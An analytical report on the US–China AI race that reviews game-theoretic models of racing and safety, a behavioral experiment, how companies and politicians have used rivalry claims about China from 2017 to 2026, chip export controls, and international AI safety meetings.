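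Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their two-state model, a lead raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because in a less decisive race a state has little reason to give up safety for a small lead that may not help it win.

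When the model includes luck, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In one example, where enmity is 0.9, the two are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that level, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge. Published test scores that show two countries nearly level in AI could therefore make both more reckless if being a few months ahead would settle the contest, but might calm them if it would not.

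Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems closer to the real situation, in which American and Chinese companies both run powerful systems long before anyone has "won". If the loser's precautions matter too, each state relies partly on the other's caution and takes less care itself. When neither state knows its own or the other's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, each chooses a little over half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it was already choosing the maximum.

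They illustrate their results with historical cases. The United States hurried its satellite program after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, while South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Early in the Second World War, physicists in several countries still published their findings on nuclear fission, but American scientists began to conceal theirs once a bomb looked achievable. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked one for each combination of conditions, and they count both an arms buildup and a hurried satellite launch as "risk". Other scholars could probably find cases that fit less well.

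In the models above, each side makes one choice, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), two states repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state may learn more while it waits, but so may its rival. A state that deploys can choose its most powerful version, which is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster, or a weaker version that it understands better.

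In this setting, a close race is not always the most dangerous. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to hold back, so the danger grows if it catches up. But a hostile state that is slightly behind may gamble because it can win only by cutting corners, so the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating.

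In this model, safer technology can also lead to more disasters. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries a risk of disaster below about 17%. Above 17%, the weaker state waits, and above about 20% the leader waits too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy versions they had held back out of fear. Large improvements still help, since a technology that almost never fails is safe even when states use it recklessly. Greater enmity never reduces the danger.

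Competition can encourage recklessness even without a foreign enemy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having people check the result. Computing power drives down the cost of automation, but checking takes human time and expertise. As the gap widens, a company can profit by using AI whose work nobody has properly checked, while the rest of society bears much of the risk. They propose making companies liable for the resulting harm. If they are right, part of the problem would remain even if hostility between the United States and China ended, because American companies would still compete with each other.

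### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Many arguments about an AI race assume that it is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The race may instead be a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag than a hare, but he will chase the hare if he expects the others to leave.

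The same race can be either game, depending on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose two countries each choose to race or to be completely careful. A country that races is certain to beat a careful rival, and if both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. Only a winner who raced can cause a disaster. The payoffs below use the values from *Racing to the Precipice*, with an enmity of 0.5.

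| What the two countries do | Payoff to the first country if racing carries a 10% chance of disaster | Payoff if it carries a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The first races, the second is careful | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| The first is careful, the second races | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Both race | 0.68 | 0.53 |

With a 10% chance of disaster, the first country does better by racing whatever the second does. The same is true for the second, so both race and get 0.68, when both would have got 0.75 by being careful. With a 30% chance, racing against a careful rival brings 0.70, which is less than the 0.75 from being careful together. Mutual caution can then last without any punishment for cheating. But mutual racing can last too, because neither country wants to be the only careful one. The game changes from the first kind to the second when the chance of disaster exceeds half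 the enmity, which is 25% in this example.

The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful is worth breaking, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. In a stag hunt, each country mainly needs to believe that the other will keep its word, but it may need to be very sure. With a 30% chance of disaster, the first country should be careful only if it is at least 78% sure that the second will be. If its leaders are 85% sure and hawkish advisers talk them down to 60%, they should race, even if the rival had intended to be careful. The rival would then have good reason to race too, which would make the advisers appear to have been right.

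Fear of the technology and fear of the rival have opposite effects in this model. If people come to believe that AI is more dangerous, a prisoner's dilemma may become a stag hunt. But if enmity then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a 30% chance of disaster is no longer high enough to sustain the stag hunt, and the countries return to a prisoner's dilemma.

In a model by Stafford and colleagues, a moderate incentive to cut corners produced something similar to a stag hunt, in which each state would hold back only if it expected the other to do so. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency, describes a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain can sometimes be self-enforcing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a comparable exchange, in which countries without nuclear weapons forgo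 them and get help with civilian nuclear technology.

### An experiment with paid players

In the models, players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how real people played a similar game. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and analyzed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

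Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company. In every round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, each company earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the company that chose unsafe development earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the company that was ahead received 100 units, worth £2, or each received 50 if they were level.

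A winner that had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had been unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. The losing company could not suffer a setback, and one company's setback did not harm the other.

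These rules rewarded a little risk-taking even in the most dangerous version. Two companies that chose safely for nine rounds would get 59 units each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, it would win outright and get 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of about 99.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate betting task, to affect how often those participants chose unsafe development, but found no such relationship.

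They added the group with a maximum risk of 10% later, and its members made unsafe choices 64% of the time. The difference in behavior was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and may not be an effect of danger, because the researchers recruited this group months after the others and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum of 60%. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

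The paper's main claims come from patterns that the researchers found after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that people were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the previous round. The odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the calculation. When the researchers allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimate fell to about 1.3 and was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.057). Retaliation is still a plausible explanation, since people often copy their opponents in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

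The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis adjusted for each player's first-round choice, and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these situations, race position had no significant effect. This finding is a poor basis for a view of American or Chinese policy.

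Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show how much competition contributed to unsafe choices. No participant represented a country, heard a speech about a foreign enemy or risked harming anyone else. A better test of rivalry narratives would tell randomly chosen players that their opponent was hostile and make a setback cost both players money. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits and also warn against interpreting their later findings as causal.

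### The risks of racing and the case for a lead

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, a war caused by the race, and humanity losing control of the winning AI.

Stafford and colleagues include an unintended nuclear war among the disasters in their model, and Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which a race could lead to war. Governments might hand more military decisions to machines, perhaps including the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated nuclear retaliation. Each side might also think AI had made it the stronger one, so that both entered a war expecting to win. If one side feared that AI would soon let its enemy find its submarines or shoot down all its missiles, it might be quick to fire in a crisis.

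The case for keeping a lead begins with the table above, where being careful alone is a country's worst outcome in both columns. If China will race whatever the United States does, American restraint will not prevent a race and may let China win it. An American hawk can add that a Chinese Communist Party with superintelligence might never lose power, in which case high enmity would be a realistic judgment.

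Armstrong's model also supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives a developer time for safety. A leader can take more precautions as the gap grows, so export controls that slow Chinese developers without speeding up American ones should reduce the danger. A leader also has discoveries to offer in exchange for restraint, as the bargain in *The IAEA Solution* requires. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI could help countries monitor arms control agreements and commit to keeping them.

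But Rendall and colleagues' objection to Aschenbrenner still applies: Washington may not use its lead to improve safety. They also note that spies could make any lead short-lived. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a hostile rival that is slightly behind may be more reckless than one that has caught up. Controls that put China a little behind could therefore be worse than no controls, while controls that put it far behind could be better than either. In a stag hunt, controls might also convince Beijing that Washington intends to race, and so destroy the confidence that would have kept both countries careful.

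The two sides are partly arguing about different policies. Rendall and colleagues mainly object to speeding up development and weakening regulation to win. The argument from Armstrong's model supports a wide lead that a country already has and is willing to use up on testing. A government could tighten both export controls and safety rules, although Beijing might notice only the export controls. The models give little support to a country that cuts its own testing to stay narrowly ahead, unless it thinks the chance of disaster is small or a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster.

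How much risk a country should accept to win also depends on how careful its rival would be. With an enmity of 0.5, winning a race that carries a 50% chance of disaster is worth exactly as much as letting a completely careful rival win. If the rival would run the same 50% risk, letting it win is worth only half as much, so racing looks better.

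## How governments and companies have used rivalry claims about AI, 2017 to 2026

Researchers who model an AI race choose a number to represent enmity, but in politics people try to raise or lower enmity with speeches, advertisements, testimony and letters to officials. Most of this material is public, and several scholars have searched it to find out who describes AI as a race and for what purpose.

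In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning that describing AI development as a race could do harm even before anyone was racing. They distinguished this danger from those of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. They acknowledged that the narrative had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But their five-page paper was an argument about what might happen, and they did not measure how often leaders talked this way.

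Later researchers examined primary documents. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, draws on congressional hearings, official speeches and companies' submissions to the White House. He argues that countries are giving up safety rules for speed that will not make them more secure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *When the Chips are Down* (2026), written with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which traces how technology companies have used the China argument. Liu presented much of the material in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article for Transformer, an online publication about AI.

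Abiri and Liu both argue from quotations they selected. These quotations are good evidence of what a company said, when it said it and what it wanted from the listener. They are weaker evidence that the claims worked, because showing that would also require looking at cases in which a lobbyist invoked China and failed. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Liu of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, such failures should be rare.

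### How the narrative spread, 2016 to 2024

Senator Ted Cruz warned in the fall of 2016 that the United States might cede leadership in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That September Russian President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", as quoted in Data Governance Hub's *Data Minefield?*. His remark is poor evidence of what Russia was doing, since Russia had no AI industry to match America's or China's. But by 2019 his view had become commonplace in the world's capitals, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding noted in 2018 that a Google search for "AI arms race" gave more than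 50,000 results, compared with fewer than 300 before 2016.

Soon after the Chinese plan, American companies used competition with China to argue against regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. His notes for the hearing, which Abiri cites, included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes are better evidence of tactics than the testimony because they connect the China argument to a threat to his own business. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes industry and security officials using the same argument against antitrust and privacy rules, and for more government support of large AI projects.

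Military contractors wanted more spending on AI. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI budget and said that China's progress "should concern all Americans". The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, won a defense contract worth $249 million in 2022. Its chief, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His claim could be true only of government or military spending, since private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI in 2024, according to figures in Abiri. Contractors gained from the budget, but the technology was also improving quickly, and generals had reasons to want it that were unrelated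 to lobbying.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". If so, Altman was inflating the threat, though one official's opinion does not settle what he believed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an American Manhattan Project. Congress set up the commission to look for security risks in trade with China, so it was likely to see AI as a security risk.

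A US Senate subcommittee held a series of hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the transcripts, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the recurring ideas. This is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that carries the country's values. Some speakers supported this argument by warning that China would win if the United States regulated AI. Another supported it by warning against copying the regulations that China already had, which does not fit well with the first warning.

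### DeepSeek and the race to win, 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1. Donald Trump took office the same day and revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, later said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months before R1's release, so R1 cannot have been the reason for it, but it did give the administration a better argument for the decision.

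The day after the inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". Povolny (2025) reported in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* that the technology chief of Palantir, another defense contractor, told investors that "we are at war with China". Povolny objects to people treating the contest as a battle over human progress that the Chinese must lose.

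That is both a military threat and what psychologists call a symbolic threat, and it leaves little to negotiate about. Listeners may also come to see anyone of Chinese descent as a threat, not just the Chinese government. In 1982, when many Americans feared Japanese carmakers, two white autoworkers in Detroit beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions, and prosecutors had to drop several of its cases against scientists.

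In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, which said that the United States had to win and that companies needed freedom from "bureaucratic red tape". By then people were citing the race to justify many different requests, including those below. The quotations come from Abiri, Transformer and Roll Call.

| Who | The claim about rivalry | The request |
|---|---|---|
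| Andreessen Horowitz, a technology investor, 2024 | A Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, and looser copyright rules for training data |
| Google, 2025 | Policy decisions will settle a "global AI competition" | Federal preemption of state laws on frontier models |
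| Anthropic, 2025 | China is advancing towards powerful AI with military uses | Federal testing of powerful models, shared intelligence on threats, and fewer barriers to using AI |
| Nvidia | America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Fewer limits on chip exports |
| Representative Andy Barr, Republican, 2026 | America is "on the precipice of losing the AI race" | More coal production |
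| Representative Gregory Meeks, Democrat, 2026 | The administration is "ceding our advantages" | Limits on selling advanced chips to China |

Some of these requests would benefit the companies that made them regardless of any competition with China. OpenAI would save money if it could train on copyrighted books without paying, and Nvidia would earn more from a larger market. The requests may still be justified. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use it to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. In January 2026, Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, complained that his colleagues kept saying they had to beat China without having a strategy for doing so.

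Claims about rivalry with China can also be used to discredit opponents. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in Washington with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a campaign group with funding from Meta, said that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centers and that lawmakers such as Sanders were falling for it. By that reasoning, even Americans who dislike data centers because of their electricity bills would be unknowingly serving China's interests.

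### State laws

The attempts to stop states from regulating AI are a good test of Sacks's "open secret", because supporters used the China argument heavily and did not always win.

California's bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The companies that would have had to do the testing gained most from the veto. But Newsom said he objected because the bill regulated models based on their size instead of how people used them, and academics and small developers had opposed it for their own reasons. A year later he signed a milder law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By then DeepSeek had made Chinese competition look much closer, so the second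 bill should have been harder to pass if fear of China had decided the first.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in a large budget bill. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the race to China without the ban. OpenAI had complained in March that a "patchwork" of state laws would undermine American leadership. A company that sells in fifty states saves money by following one rule, whoever its foreign competitors are, and it saves even more if Congress writes no rule at all. But in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. State officials of both parties had objected to losing their power to protect children and consumers. Few senators wanted to defend a vote for the ban to their constituents, and the argument about China did not persuade them to do so.

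In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not void those laws, since only a court or Congress can do that. Trump did not need the support of the senators who had blocked the ban on such laws, so the order is evidence of how much he wanted preemption but little evidence of whether the China argument had become more persuasive.

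### Chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia lost sales as a result, so commercial lobbying is a poor explanation for the decision. An article in Transformer traces it partly to a small group of officials and researchers who believed that AGI might arrive soon and that whoever built it first would have a lasting advantage. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded some of the research institutes involved and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

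Companies disagree about selling chips to China partly because they define winning the AI race differently. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that democracies should form an "entente" that develops AI quickly and denies chips to its rivals. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democracies. On this view, AGI decides the contest, and selling chips to China helps a rival win it. David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, Nvidia's sales in China help the United States win, because they keep Chinese developers from switching to Chinese hardware. The first view also suits Anthropic's business, since it competes with Chinese laboratories, and the second suits Nvidia's, since it sells to them.

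Trump adopted the second theory, though unevenly. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that his administration promised to win the race in the same month that it allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip to China. *A Strategy of Extraction*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, acknowledges a serious debate about whether denying China chips slows it down or speeds up its own chip industry, but argues that the administration ignored this debate and sold access in return for a share of the proceeds. Meeks accused the administration of using the controls as a "bargaining chip" in tariff talks. The revenue, the trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying all help explain the sales, which officials described as part of winning the race.

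The evidence on what the controls achieved partly supports both sides. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that they made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable, but that Chinese developers adapted with better software and with models that need less computing power. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that Washington's restrictions and Beijing's responses are reinforcing each other, which would be a security dilemma, and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage over the United States in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, adds that the American approach could wreck progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Neither argument shows that China would have been more cooperative if it had been able to buy chips freely.

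### Amodei's request and Trump's refusal

In July 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". On 12 September 2026 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

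Trump refused within two days. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Rendall and colleagues also quote his claim that "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so".

A general slowdown might benefit a company near the front by making it harder for others to overtake. This could explain part of Amodei's proposal, but not why Anthropic accepted outside evaluators before anyone else had to. Trump's refusal is also hard to attribute to lobbying by the leading laboratories, since the heads of several had just endorsed a slower pace. Other companies and investors still wanted speed. Zuckerberg had called in August for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Trump had also opposed limits on AI since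 his first day in office, so he may have meant what he said.

Trump's reason was still strange. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead allows a country to be careful, so someone who believes that America has one should find it easier to slow down. Trump instead treated slowing down as a threat to the lead. He did accept some cooperation later that month, when he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News reported.

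### How large is the lead?

Politicians give different answers about whether America is ahead of China in AI, depending on what they want. Barr, who wanted more coal, said in January 2026 that America was about to lose because China was building coal-fired power plants. Trump said in September that America was a year or more ahead.

The best-known measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models come from Stanford University's AI Index of 2025, which Abiri uses. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, the best American model scored 9.3% higher than its closest Chinese rival in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher in February 2025. Because the scores work like chess ratings, a 1.7% lead at a score of around 1,400 means that people prefer the American model in about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

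On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. This drop exaggerates the convergence, because the best models already answered most of the questions correctly and had little room to improve, so a harder test might have shown a wider gap. All these figures are also too old to check Trump's claim of September 2026, since companies have replaced the models several times.

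The difference in resources is much larger. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China in 2025, according to estimates in Abiri. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure per company. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and the race to AGI were all that mattered.

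Chinese developers can stay close to their American competitors with less money because they can read published research, study open models and hire people who have worked at American laboratories. The price of running a model of a given quality also fell 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. DeepSeek reported training costs of about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, though Abiri notes that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher.

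Abiri concludes that a lead in AI lasts for months, so a country that gives up safety rules to extend it is accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit. This is a strong objection to promises of a lasting lead, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence could use those few months to stop everyone else. Abiri accepts that the argument depends on what a short lead can deliver. To people who expect AI to advance explosively, a narrow gap makes every month seem more urgent.

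### What China is trying to do

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that the strong form of the AI race narrative, a race for global dominance, "began as" a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

China's planning documents give him some support. The AI+ Initiative, its main national blueprint for the technology, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing's March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one project, which it would probably have to do to overtake American laboratories. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American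 competitors.

Abiri, by contrast, says that party leaders treat AI as a contest for national survival and trim any restraint that slows it down. In 2018 Xi ordered China to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a "strategic technology" and told officials to master advanced chips. These statements show ambition and a wish to be independent of foreign suppliers, but they do not mention survival. Abiri himself warns that evidence on Beijing's intentions is circumstantial because its deliberations are secret. A secret program would also leave few traces in published plans, so the lack of any mention in the AI+ Initiative cannot prove that none exists.

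Abroad, Chinese officials talk mostly about development and human control. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says AI should always remain under human control. At Britain's AI safety summit that November, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui said all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. A few months earlier, China's ambassador to the UN had accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony". This language also serves Beijing's interests. If every country has a right to develop AI, American chip controls violate that right. And the Communist Party gives up little by endorsing human control, because it already dictates what Chinese chatbots may write.

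DeepSeek caught up with American companies while working under Chinese regulation, which does not fit the American claim that regulation means defeat. In July 2023 China dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, apparently to help its companies, but it still required security assessments, algorithm filings and respect for "core socialist values". Many of these rules concern censorship and do little for safety. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that a heavily regulated company can compete, but does not prove that safety rules would place little burden on companies.

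European and Indian officials more often speak of sovereignty, by which they mean not having to depend on foreigners, whether allies or rivals, for an essential technology. In February 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which it treated as similar risks to government data. Talk of sovereignty can appear alongside talk of competition, as when the European Union declared in April 2025 that it wanted to become a global leader in AI. When Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans in Paris against "excessive regulation" and working with authoritarian regimes, he was asking them to join the American side of a race that many of them would rather avoid.

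Seeking sovereignty in AI gives a government less reason to drop safety rules than seeking to beat a rival does, because one country can succeed without another losing. It can still be very expensive, and some of the money goes to American companies. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* points out that these companies may win support from the many governments that now want their own AI, as well as from Washington.

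### The case that the rivalry is real

China has no crash program for AGI, but it could still gain economic and military power by putting good AI into every factory, even if it never builds superintelligence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that Americans are focused on the wrong contest. China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, educates about half of the world's AI researchers and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

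Americans also have reasons other than profit to care which country leads in AI. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for communications policy, told Roll Call that China uses data to monitor its citizens and uses networks to suppress dissent, and that countries that adopt its technology may also adopt some of these practices. Critics of the race narrative seldom deny what Beijing does at home, but they doubt that weaker American safety rules would change it.

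Both governments have also made sacrifices for the competition, which are better evidence than speeches that they believe in it. In 2025 new American export controls were set to cost Nvidia about $8 billion of sales in one quarter. Beijing told its leading AI researchers and executives to avoid traveling to the United States, and the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI. In April 2026 US regulators tightened their rules for Chinese laboratories that test electronics, and Beijing protested. Marina Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, sees such moves as part of a contest to control the next generation of AI.

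### Belief and tactics

Private statements help separate sincere warnings from tactical ones, because speakers gain less from exaggerating when voters cannot hear them. The news site Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had talked publicly about ethics and jobs but privately described every move as a way to keep China from getting ahead. If the report is accurate, these officials believed in the rivalry more strongly than they let the public know, which is the opposite of threat inflation. However, Axios was summarizing and may have made their remarks sound stronger than they were.

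Changes of position are harder to interpret. Zuckerberg went jogging in Tiananmen Square in 2016, when Facebook hoped to return to China, and warned senators about Chinese companies in 2018. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in early 2025 and said democracies should lead in AI. Both companies changed their language when their interests changed, but China's AI industry also became much stronger in those years, which might have changed an honest observer's mind too.

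For some people, belief and financial interest favor the same policies. After Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, he started an investment fund that holds shares in energy and chip companies and now manages more than $1.5 billion. He stands to profit if the United States builds what he urged it to build. But someone who sincerely expected an AI race would also buy those shares, so we cannot tell from the fund whether his belief or his financial interest came first.

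The Chinese government has little reason to care whether Americans who call AI a war believe what they say. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI action plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this sentence had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

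## What happened to international cooperation, 2023 to 2026

Events in 2025 roughly fit the idea that talk of a race makes cooperation on AI safety harder, but events in 2026 fit it less well. In 2025, as the talk grew louder, the United States refused to sign an international declaration and removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute. In 2026, Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, even as Trump continued to say that America had to win.

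None of the outcomes below is a treaty, and none is binding in law.

| Meeting | What came out of it | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of the most capable AI | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risks, with no joint statement | The United States and China took part |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety promises by companies | 16 companies, one of them Chinese |
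| Lima, November 2024 | Statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | 61 countries and blocs, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits, with voluntary projects | 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organizations |
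| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Trump and Xi |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" with no published content | Announced by Trump |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China on 17 October 2023, two weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. China sent a vice minister anyway and signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks and meet again, but did not promise to limit anything.

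Biden and Xi agreed that month to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

The closest thing to a limit on development came from companies. In Seoul, a week after the Geneva talks, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below certain thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, and no outsider could enforce the promise.

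In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. Neither gave up much by agreeing, since neither had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine, and the United States had already made a similar commitment on its own in 2022. Two weeks later, the United States tightened its chip controls again.

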